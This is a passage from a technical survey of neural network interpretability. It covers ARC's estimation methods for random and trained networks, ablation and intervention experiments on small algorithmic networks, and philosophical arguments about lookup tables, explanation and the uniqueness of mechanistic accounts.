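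In a wide network, every sum has many terms, so the distributions stay close to normal. If the network has n neurons in each layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The method needs adjustments for combinations in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

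They proved that the method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same average error. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the network is wide enough.
- The neurons apply a polynomial function, though the experiments use the usual kind of neuron and get similar results.
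- The squared error that one is aiming for is at most on the order of 1/n².

They then tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. They still used sampling to check the estimates, running each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages.

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for the same FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
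| 8 | larger than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The comparison counts FLOPs, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method often runs slower than sampling because nobody has optimized the code.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the networks so that an output is 1 if its last neuron receives a value above 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Events with a probability below 1 in 5,695 usually don't appear in that many samples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The method was off by less than 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it remained more accurate than the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million. ARC cares about this because training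 on samples can miss a rare but disastrous output, and the conditions that produce it may be more common once people use the system.

Deep networks remain difficult. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest in 2026, asked entrants to predict each neuron's average activation from the weights more accurately than by running the network many times. Two entries describe versions of the method for networks with 32 layers. One of them, *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), describes a program that carries means, second-order statistics and some third-order statistics through all the layers, using correction rules learned in training. Using these rules means assuming that a new network resembles the training networks, which is closer to generalizing from examples than to deducing the averages from the weights.

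Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, uses calibration to keep the calculation stable. A follow-up, *Phase 1 write-up* (2026), tested the prediction that weights alone would identify which networks are hard to estimate. Some networks were consistently harder than others, but the prediction did not hold up.

### What training adds

The method works on a random network without an explanation because the network has no structure to explain. Training adds structure, so treating the weights of the trained modular addition network as random would give an estimated accuracy of about 1 in 113, or 0.9%, when its accuracy is close to 100%. The difference comes from the clocks that training built into the weights.

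ARC compares its project to a proof by induction, which proves a starting case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the starting case, since every network begins with random weights. ARC's researchers also want a rule that updates an explanation each time training adjusts the weights, but they don't have one. Their current method tracks the simplest departures from a normal distribution, but training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and the explanation would have to identify them.

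So far, the results on trained networks are modest. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to supply the structure.

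*Low probability estimation*, a talk (Hilton, 2025), describes an earlier ARC experiment on estimating how often trained language models produce rare outputs. The models had one to four layers and about a million weights. The researchers picked words that a model would rank first for fewer than 1 in 100,000 random inputs, and in some cases as few as 1 in a billion. Each method got as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. The best method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. It drew more of the inputs likely to produce the word, then corrected the estimate for this. The internal method used only the last layer, so the result is little evidence of what a full account of the weights could achieve, but it shows that plain sampling is a weak baseline for rare events.

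### Does every surprising property have a reason?

ARC's program assumes that there is an explanation to find. Timothy Gowers has described a similar belief among mathematicians, that an apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, they would look for an explanation, even though nobody has proved that all digits are equally common. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, tries to turn this belief into a precise conjecture about finite domains that are too large to check.

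The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits in such a way that every output comes from exactly one input. Some of these circuits have an unusual property: no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. In a circuit that shuffles strings at random, each of them has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is about

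(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 5, a computer can quickly check all 1,024 inputs, and the chance that a random circuit has the property is roughly 1 in 10¹⁴. For n = 100, nobody could check all 2²⁰⁰ inputs. Yet some circuits obviously have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in zeros into one ending in ones, which fully explains why it has the property for every n.

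Neyman conjectures that something similar is true of all circuits with the property. There should be an efficient program that checks a circuit together with an explanation whose length is at most polynomial in the circuit's size. For every circuit with the property, some explanation should make the program accept. For 99% of random circuits, no explanation should.

The 99% requirement is weaker than a demand for proofs. If the program could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in computer science that most researchers doubt. The 99% version lets the program accept some circuits that lack the property but have a good reason to be likely candidates. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Nobody has proved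 the conjecture, and Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it. If it is false, ARC might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

The conjecture requires a reason only for coincidences far beyond what chance would produce. Hilton explains that 10 bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about 10 of them will happen by luck, and those need no reason.

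The reason also doesn't have to be interesting. Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 has memorized its whole table. Its perfect score would be extremely unlikely with random weights, and the explanation is that its weights store all 12,769 answers. That explanation satisfies the principle, but it is about as long as the table and doesn't provide the kind of understanding that the clocks do.

### Finding the explanation, and trusting it

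Even if an explanation exists, the finished weights may not be enough to find it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn anything from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs. This technique is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would reveal nothing more than running the network would.

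ARC's researchers plan to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In this version of the matching sampling principle, a second program builds the explanation alongside training and uses at most about as much computation as training does, so the total computation could roughly double. Because the explanation depends on the history of the weights as well as their final values, this method wouldn't work for someone who has only the finished network.

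ARC's researchers expect the structure of large networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. They use "explanation" to mean a formal object that an estimation program takes as input. It could be as long as the network and just as hard to read, and people would see only the estimate. This conflicts with the aim of most research on how networks work, including the analysis by Nanda and colleagues, which aimed to show that a person could follow how the network adds.

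ARC also doesn't require the estimation program to check that an explanation is true. Its researchers argue that the check is unnecessary if the process that builds explanations is reliable on average over many training runs. A false explanation in a compact proof can only lower the guaranteed accuracy, but in a mechanistic estimate it can make a dangerous network look safe, so people have to trust the process that produced the explanation.

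## Experiments that change the weights

A complete table covers only one setting of a network's weights, and even a tiny network has far more possible settings than anyone could test. Ten 32-bit weights have 2³²⁰ possible settings, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and the modular addition network has 226,000 weights.

Rerunning all 12,769 pairs after each change works well for a handful of changes, but the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of weights, even if the only change allowed is setting weights to zero.

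| Weights set to zero at once | Possible choices | Forward passes to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226,000 | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A weight-derived account can cover a whole class of such changes at once, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each of the 57,856 weights from the neurons to the logits changes by at most δ. Each logit is a sum of neuron outputs multiplied by these weights, and a neuron's output is never negative. No logit can therefore change by more than δ · S, where S is the largest total output of the neurons on any pair. The correct answer's lead over a rival can shrink by at most twice that amount. If m is the smallest lead on any pair, the network still answers every pair correctly whenever

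2 · δ · S < m

Running the network on all the pairs gives S and m, but the rule comes from the network's structure. Even if each weight could only go up or down by exactly δ, the rule would cover 2⁵⁷⁸⁵⁶ altered networks. It is a worst-case rule, so it doesn't cover larger changes that happen to be harmless.

The cubic proof by Gross and colleagues holds for any weights, so it also gives a valid lower bound on the accuracy of every altered network. Its program has to run once for each version, but a researcher could check about four million versions with the computation needed to test one network on every input. The bound might be low for a network that no longer works the way the proof assumes.

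### Removing parts of a network

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a network to see what changes. Nanda and colleagues used ablations to check their account of the modular addition network, in which only five of the 56 possible frequencies matter. They split the logits for all pairs into waves, set the waves at one frequency to zero, and measured the loss. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing any of the others did not raise it.

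The formula for the logits also indicates that removing one frequency should make the network much less confident, but the idealized version should still answer correctly. With all strengths set to 1, removing the wave at frequency 52 cuts the correct answer's lead over the answers at distance 16 from 2.41 to 0.76, and the lead can't reach zero while any wave remains.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed other parts:

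| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the outputs of 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' outputs that depend on a + b, at the five frequencies | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron outputs that carry the five waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations | 5.27 |

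Removing the ten combinations leaves the network worse than guessing, because its loss is then above 4.73, the loss it would have if it gave all 113 answers the same score. Several of the other changes improve the network, as using the formula's scores did.

Most of these experiments are weaker tests than they look, because they don't change any weights. Removing frequencies from the logits shows which parts of the output matter for the score, but it is just arithmetic that anyone with the complete table of logits could do without seeing the network. Removing the ten combinations, however, has exactly the same effect as deleting them from the last set of weights, so it does show how the network responds to an edit.

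The researchers also removed the five frequencies from snapshots of the network taken during training. While the clocks were forming, the loss on the training pairs stayed roughly flat in the intact network but rose steadily without the five frequencies, so the network came to depend increasingly on the clocks.

A list of harmful removals applies only to the network it came from, since networks that start from different random weights use different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which networks with one layer of neurons and no attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. For modulus 113, 56 frequencies are available. If a network used all 56 waves at strength 1, the correct answer would score 56.5 higher than every wrong one, and removing any one wave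 would leave a gap of at least 54.5. Such a removal would barely affect this network, though it does serious damage to a network with five waves.

Gross and colleagues tested a simpler prediction on their networks that find the largest of four numbers. According to their account, a number's share of attention depends on its size and hardly at all on its position. The part of the attention scores that depends on position averages about 0.31, while increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24. When they set the position-dependent part to zero in all 151 networks, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. As the account predicted, the networks didn't need this part, but the result doesn't test the account of how the remaining parts find the largest number.

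### Swapping, flipping and adding noise

Researchers have changed the networks that compose rearrangements of five objects in a wider range of ways. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 of these networks and first removed neurons. To test their account, in which a neuron treats a family of rearrangements alike, they scored every neuron by how much its values vary within families compared with how much they vary overall. A score of 0 means the neuron fits the account perfectly, and a score of 1 or more means the families explain none of the variation.

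Removing all neurons with a score of 1 or more left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and it fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is limited evidence because more than 99% of all neurons scored below 1, so a network with 128 neurons typically lost about one. A lower cutoff gives better evidence. The median network had 24 neurons with a score above 0.00001, and removing all neurons above that cutoff left at least three quarters of the networks with 100% accuracy. At a cutoff of 0.0000001, the accuracy of many networks fell sharply, although the median was still 100% with 42 neurons removed.

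They then made changes whose effects should depend on how the neurons work. A typical neuron adds one value from the first rearrangement to one from the second. In their example, each value can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two values sum to 0 exactly when the composed rearrangement belongs to the neuron's family, as in 4 + (−4). Flipping the signs of both values preserves this, since −4 + 4 is also 0. Flipping only the first gives −4 + (−4) = −8, so the network should fail.

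A neuron outputs zero both when its sum cancels and when its sum is negative, so the two cases look the same in a single neuron's output. The network has to compensate with other neurons. If each neuron returned the absolute value of its sum instead, its output would be zero only when the sum cancels, and the network should do better than it did after training.

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
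|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flip the signs of both inputs' values | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flip the signs for the first input only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Flip the signs for the second input only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.8 |
| Add noise that averages 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 0.029 |
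| Use the absolute value in each neuron | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

All the results went in the expected direction. In the three rows with noise, the noise has a spread of 1 and is added to the sums entering the neurons. Noise that pushes the sums up does more damage than noise that pushes them down, because a neuron cuts off negative sums anyway. The last row is the most striking, since few people would expect a network to improve when someone replaces the operation it was trained with. Stander and colleagues use this improvement as evidence against the explanation by Chughtai and colleagues, which gives no reason to expect it.

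Wu and colleagues were not convinced by these experiments. They made the same changes to a network they knew could not use such families, and the results went in the same direction. In their view, interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. Compact proofs can provide strong evidence for an explanation but are weaker as evidence against one.

Exchanging the embeddings would break almost any network that stores its two inputs in separate tables, so the resulting loss of 4.8, the same as guessing among 120 answers, doesn't favor one explanation over another. The more surprising results follow from the formula that Wu and colleagues proposed. Each neuron's output is again half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the half-input parts cancel in the sum over all 25 pairs of corners. Flipping both signs therefore changes nothing,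 and using the absolute value in every neuron roughly doubles the logits. This doubles the correct answer's lead over every other answer, which roughly squares a loss this small. The loss would fall from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss was lower still.

Wu and colleagues also list gaps in the account based on families. Many different sets of values cancel on the right pairs, and some would nearly cancel on many wrong pairs too, which would ruin the network. The account doesn't identify what makes the learned values good or determine the weights from the neurons to the logits. It omits another set of weights that the network adds to the logits. Changes as coarse as flipping every sign can't fill these gaps. A sharper test would be a change for which two explanations predict different results.

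Stander and colleagues had complete access to a small network and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, but they still found it difficult to be confident. They recommend treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it by intervening.

### Noise as a test of estimates

Adding noise to the weights can also test whether an estimate of a network's accuracy depends on understanding the network. The Alignment Research Center's network for finding the second largest of ten numbers is 95.3% accurate, so a program that always returns 95% would estimate its accuracy almost exactly without using the weights. The center therefore recommends adding enough noise to change the accuracy significantly and measuring the squared error of the estimate across many noisy copies. A fixed guess fails this test because the accuracy varies from copy to copy.

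The center considers testing a method on networks trained from different random starting weights better than testing it on noisy copies of one network, though it takes more resources. AlgZoo includes several networks with the same design for this purpose. Noisy copies show whether the estimate follows the effects of weight changes near one trained network, while newly trained networks show whether the method still works when training finds a different solution.

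For the ten-weight network, which finds the smaller of two numbers, the explanation itself describes the effect of a change. If p and q differ by a small fraction ε in both of the wedges that contain the line x = y, the share of wrong answers is about

ε ÷ 2π

Changing the weights so that ε rises from the trained network's 1/2,048 to 1% would raise the error rate from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 630. This holds for any altered weights that still pass the explanation's other checks, such as those on the signs of the ten weights.

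An explanation can also suggest how to improve a network. The error formula gives zero when p equals q, and the researchers achieved this in a handmade version by setting all ten weights to 1 or −1.

Building a good network by hand is only partial evidence that researchers understand the trained one, because a person who knows the task could design a network from scratch. The handmade network for ten numbers has 726 weights, whereas the trained one has 432. The handmade network's high accuracy shows that keeping track of ten maximums is a good way to do the task, but the trained network may do something else with most of its neurons. The ten-weight correction is more convincing because it removes a particular fault that the explanation identified and leaves the layout unchanged.

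### Further training and editing

Further training changes all of a network's weights at once, and nobody chooses the individual changes. Researchers can still sometimes predict the result from an account of the mechanism, as Varma and colleagues did with ungrokking, a network's return to memorizing.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects a network's existing abilities. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on a new, usually narrower, task. They used tasks generated by explicit rules so they could know what the network had learned beforehand. Fine-tuning changed the outputs as intended, but they found that the original mechanism usually survived. The network had learned a small addition, which they call a wrapper, that changed how it used the old ability. When they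 trained it briefly on a task that needed that ability, it recovered the ability much faster than a network could have learned it from scratch.

Testing every input after fine-tuning would establish that the old behavior was gone, but not whether a few more steps of training could bring it back. A researcher could do the extra training and test again, but the result would only cover the training data they tried. Looking inside the network could reveal, before any further training, that the old mechanism is still there and the behavior might return.

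Knowing where a network stores something doesn't always show how to change it, however. Stander and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that methods for explaining networks can mislead. The paper examines a technique for locating facts in language models. Researchers corrupt the model's input until it no longer produces a fact, then restore its internal activations one place at a time to see where this brings the fact back. Other researchers had used the results to choose which layer's weights to edit to make the model state a different fact.

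When Hase and colleagues located facts by restoring activations, a fact's location did not predict which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in other layers. One possible reason is that restoring activations shows where information passes through the model on its way to the answer, while an edit only has to override that answer, which may be possible in many places.

This result is consistent with the successes on small networks. Setting p equal to q worked because the researchers had derived how the answer depends on those two numbers, whereas the locating technique only measures how much each place matters. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what the changed weights will compute and how later parts of the network will use their output.

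### Same outputs, different responses to errors

Two programs can give identical outputs on every input and still respond differently to internal errors. Suppose one program stores an answer once, and another stores three copies and returns the majority answer. Their outputs match when there are no errors, but if each reading of a stored answer independently fails 1% of the time, the first program is wrong 1% of the time and the second only about 0.03%, assuming the vote itself is reliable.

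Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop a general theory of such differences for Turing machines, which are idealized computers that follow a short list of rules while reading and writing symbols on a tape. A second machine runs the program by reading its rules from a tape, and it sometimes misreads an entry. For each entry i in the rules and each input x, they count the single misreadings that make the output wrong, and call this number gᵢ(x). They then define a function H, the average over all inputs of the squared probability of a wrong output. H is zero when the program is correct and nothing is misread, and its curvature around that point is

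½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)

Here wᵢ measures how likely a misreading of type i is. If an error never matters, the function is flat in that direction. If two errors never affect the same input, the product of their effects is always zero. A program that handles two kinds of input with separate sets of rules therefore produces a pattern of zeros in the curvature.

The paper's main example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It runs for two steps on six inputs, the strings of one or two letters, so testing every input is trivial. Its six rules can be misread in 30 ways, and 24 of these misreadings are harmless on all six inputs if only one occurs. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes after finding an A, because it never leaves the accepting state. But misreading the rule that keeps it in that state makes it reject A, AB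 and AA. Two errors that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. If the machine overwrites an A with a B and then misreads the rule for seeing a B in the accepting state, it rejects the input A.

The six answers in the complete table reveal none of this. They would be the same for a machine in which every misreading was fatal. The differences come from the rules, and Murfet and Troiani argue that they affect learning as well. They consider a learner that uses Bayes' rule to weigh possible programs against n examples. If two programs fit the examples equally well, the learner eventually favors the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ, a number that is lower when more changes to the program leave its outputs nearly unchanged. The ratio of the weights given to the regions around the two programs grows roughly as

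n^(λ₂ − λ₁)

When the λ values of two programs differ by one half, a learner with 10,000 examples gives about 100 times as much weight to the region around the more tolerant program. The upper limit on λ is smaller for a program that can correct errors. For the 24 harmless misreadings alone, that limit is 6, compared with 12 for a program that corrects none.

The evidence for the central claim is mostly theoretical. Murfet and Troiani also look at a second machine, found by computer search, that gives the same answers by different rules. They compare the two machines on one misreading, in which the machine stays in the rejecting state after finding an A. This error could occur at eight points in the calculation. In both machines, only one of the eight changes an answer, and only for the input BA. The two machines therefore give the same result in the only direct comparison, and the researchers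 explain that the differences between the machines don't affect this rule.

So the theory shows that programs with equal outputs can respond differently to errors, but not how often this happens among programs that people write or training produces. The results also depend on how one encodes the program and what kinds of errors one allows. The prediction about learning holds in the limit of many examples, and Murfet and Troiani caution that terms they leave out may matter when there are fewer. They hypothesize that the same connection between internal structure and sensitivity holds in neural networks.

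## Arguments about lookup tables, explanation and uniqueness

Two programs with the same outputs can respond differently to errors, but that difference matters only if errors occur. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that how a system produces its answers matters even when no errors occur.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The test suggests defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block attacked this definition by describing an unintelligent machine that satisfies it.

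The machine's programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in that time. The programmers keep the conversations in which every second line is a sensible reply, such as the one a particular Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

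This machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one a programmer thought of. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the other game. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. His claim only excludes certain processes and doesn't require any particular one. He admits he can't define the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks.

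Nobody could build this machine. Block assumes that about 10¹⁵ sentences of twenty words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible.

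A lookup table for addition modulo 113 is easy to build. It stores 12,769 answers in 11 kilobytes and gives the same answers as the network that adds on clocks. Block's argument about when a system deserves to be called intelligent implies that it could be wrong to describe the two in the same way, but the argument gives no reason to expect that knowing the process will help anyone predict the answers. There are also intermediate cases between the network and the table. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some answers in advance and storing them, and they could gradually turn the clock network into a table by doing this one pair at a time.

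### Ruling out a table by its size

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a judge can rule it out with a short test, given a very weak assumption about physics.

His argument begins with sampling. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it replies sensibly in more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is below about 1 in 500, and for more than 750 of 1,000 it is below 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of all possible conversations, tested or not. If it works by memory, it has to store replies for all the conversations it can handle, and their number grows exponentially with conversation length.

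English carries about one bit of information per character, so a machine can memorize replies only for conversations up to roughly this length:

characters ≈ log₂(bits of storage)

Shieber's deliberately generous estimate is that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. This limits a memorized conversation to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would allow only about 800 words, or less than five minutes. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he also accounted for the time signals need to travel through such a large store. He later summarized the resulting limit as a few seconds in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015).

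Block had anticipated part of this reply. He says that anyone who amends the definition of intelligence to exclude machines whose storage grows exponentially concedes that the inside of the machine matters. Shieber agrees, but argues that good behavior, together with a limit on size, can show that a machine isn't of this kind without anyone looking inside it. He says only that Block's machine is no reason to doubt that passing the test proves intelligence, without claiming that it does.

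The same reasoning applies to small neural networks, whose storage size is known exactly. The table compares the bits needed to list every answer with the bits in the weights, at 32 bits per weight.

| Network | Bits to list every answer | Bits in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 87,000 | 7.2 million |
| Largest of four numbers | 101 million | 266,000 |
| Largest of twenty numbers | 8 × 10³⁶ | about 280,000 |
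| Aircraft advisories, large network | 280 million | 19 million |

The networks in the last three rows can't contain a plain list of their answers, so their high accuracy shows that they exploit some regularity in the task. We can conclude this without examining the weights. For the networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, even random sampling can provide the evidence of accuracy.

For addition modulo 113, the argument from size can't rule out a lookup table, because the weights have room for 83 copies of it. If the network was trained on the full table, there are also no unseen pairs to test for memorization, so the way to tell is to find the clocks in the weights.

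A network's size also doesn't show which regularity it uses. The Clock and Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues both add perfectly, and a network too small to store a lookup table could still use either method. A network can mix methods, for instance by applying a rule to most inputs and memorizing the exceptions.

### What makes something an explanation

Philosophers disagree about what turns a correct description into an explanation, and their answers favor different benefits of reading the weights.

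The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if certain factors had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, since pushing the needle down would not bring rain. A fall in air pressure does help explain the storm, because changing the pressure would change the weather.

By this standard, a complete table is a kind of explanation. It shows that if the second number had been 51 instead of 50, the answer to (100, 50) would have been 38 instead of 37, and it does the same for every other change of input. But it doesn't show what would happen if the weights were different. The account of the clocks does. For example, it predicts that the network would still answer correctly, but with a much smaller margin, if it lost one of its five waves. Woodward's view therefore supports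 the claim that an explanation helps by predicting the effects of changes, especially if it covers many changes at once, like the previous section's rule for small changes to the last set of weights. The view gives no special value to shortness, and it leaves little room for a reason why the network works beyond the facts about what would make it work differently.

**Proofs that explain.** "This network answers every pair correctly" is a mathematical statement, and philosophers of mathematics have long debated whether some proofs explain a theorem while others only show that it is true. Marc Lange's *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) uses an example small enough to check case by case. If you write the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's keypad forward and then backward, as in 123321 or 741147, the resulting number is divisible by 37. There are 16 such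 numbers.

Sixteen divisions prove this, but they make it look like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

111,111 · a + 12,210 · d = 1,221 · (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Lange's view is that this proof explains the result because it treats all 16 numbers alike, through a feature they share. Testing a network on every input is like doing the 16 divisions, while the proof that the clocks give the right answer highest score treats every pair alike. Lange's view therefore supports the claim that an account of the mechanism supplies a reason. The unified proof is also shorter, but the gain in length is a side effect.

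Mark Steiner had proposed a different test in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). Under his test, a proof explains if it depends on a property that characterizes the objects in the theorem, so that replacing them with related objects and adjusting the proof produces new theorems. One of his examples uses prime factorization to prove that √2 is irrational, and the same method shows which other square roots are irrational.

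The proof for the clocks passes this test. It uses the fact that 113 is prime. If the modulus were 112, a wrong answer 8 away from the right one would sit in the same place as the right one on the clocks with frequencies 14 and 42, because 14 × 8 and 42 × 8 are both multiples of 112. A network with only these two clocks would give 13 wrong answers the same score as the right one, and adding a clock with frequency 41 would separate them. The adjusted proof shows that the formula works whenever no whole number above 1 divides the modulus and all the frequencies. The complete table for 113, by contrast, contains no information about 112, so a researcher would have to train another network and test 12,544 new pairs. Steiner's view thus supports predictions about changes to the task instead of changes to the weights.

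Michael Resnik and David Kushner, in *Explanation, Independence and Realism in Mathematics* (1987), objected that no proof explains by its nature, and that whether it does depends on what the person asking wants to know. This fits the network fairly well, since the table fully answers whether it ever fails but not why it succeeds on pairs it never saw in training.

These views are harder to apply to a real network, because the elegant proof concerns the idealized formula, which the trained network only approximates. The proofs that cover the actual weights are less elegant. In the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, the step that reduces four numbers to three treats all sequences alike, but the program then checks about 179,000 combinations one by one. Lange's distinction between explaining and checking is therefore a matter of degree here. If a network has memorized its table, there may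 be no unified proof to find, and checking every pair would then be the only explanation.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression. In their account, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. But compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand.

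They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. A behaviorally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also has intermediate steps that match what the network computes at each layer. The rule "add modulo 113" and a lookup table are both behaviorally faithful to the clock network, but neither has steps that match the network's embedding, attention heads and neurons. On this view, testing the outputs on every input cannot confirm an explanation of how the network computes them.

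A record of every activation on all 12,769 pairs would match the network perfectly at every layer, but it would still be a much larger lookup table. An explanation has to match the network's steps and also compress them, but a shorter account usually matches less closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right balance depends on the user. Someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer the network roughly. They also assume that networks contain an explanation worth extracting, but note that some networks may have memorized answers or rely on a collection of faulty shortcuts.

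Researchers need evidence that the steps match, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field often claims more than its experiments establish. They list the gaps that a researcher has to cross:

- A quantity that someone can read from a network's activations may play no part in its answer.
- A component that affects the answer when removed may do any of several different jobs.
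- Knowing the job of each component doesn't show how the components depend on one another.
- A mechanism found in one network may be a detail of that network, while only a more abstract pattern recurs in others.

Their example for the second gap comes from songbirds. A zebra finch stops singing normally when researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but it recovers after a while if the region is permanently damaged. The sudden change disrupts other regions that depend on this one, so the lost song doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. Similarly, in neural networks, later components can partly make up for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input.

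Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs and deriving what should change, where, and what should stay the same. Their paper offers principles and historical cases, not a new experiment. The dispute over networks that compose permutations illustrates how correct predictions can fail to identify the mechanism. Stander and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of flipping signs and adding noise, but Wu and colleagues then showed that a different mechanism responds in the same way.

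### How many accounts fit one network?

Even if researchers require an explanation of a network to match what they find inside it, several conflicting explanations might qualify. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation as well as every input.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are four possible input pairs, and the network has two hidden layers of three neurons. They trained it with a little random noise in the inputs. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One way is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and then combine the results. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and then report whether either holds.

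Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues used both. One way is to start with a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is deleted, and assign a logical operation to each of its neurons. The operation must be one that fits the neuron's activations when they are sorted into 0s and 1s in some way. The XOR network had 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, which had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

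The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test a match, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm always give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tested two of them on this network. Both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

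Larger networks gave more explanations:

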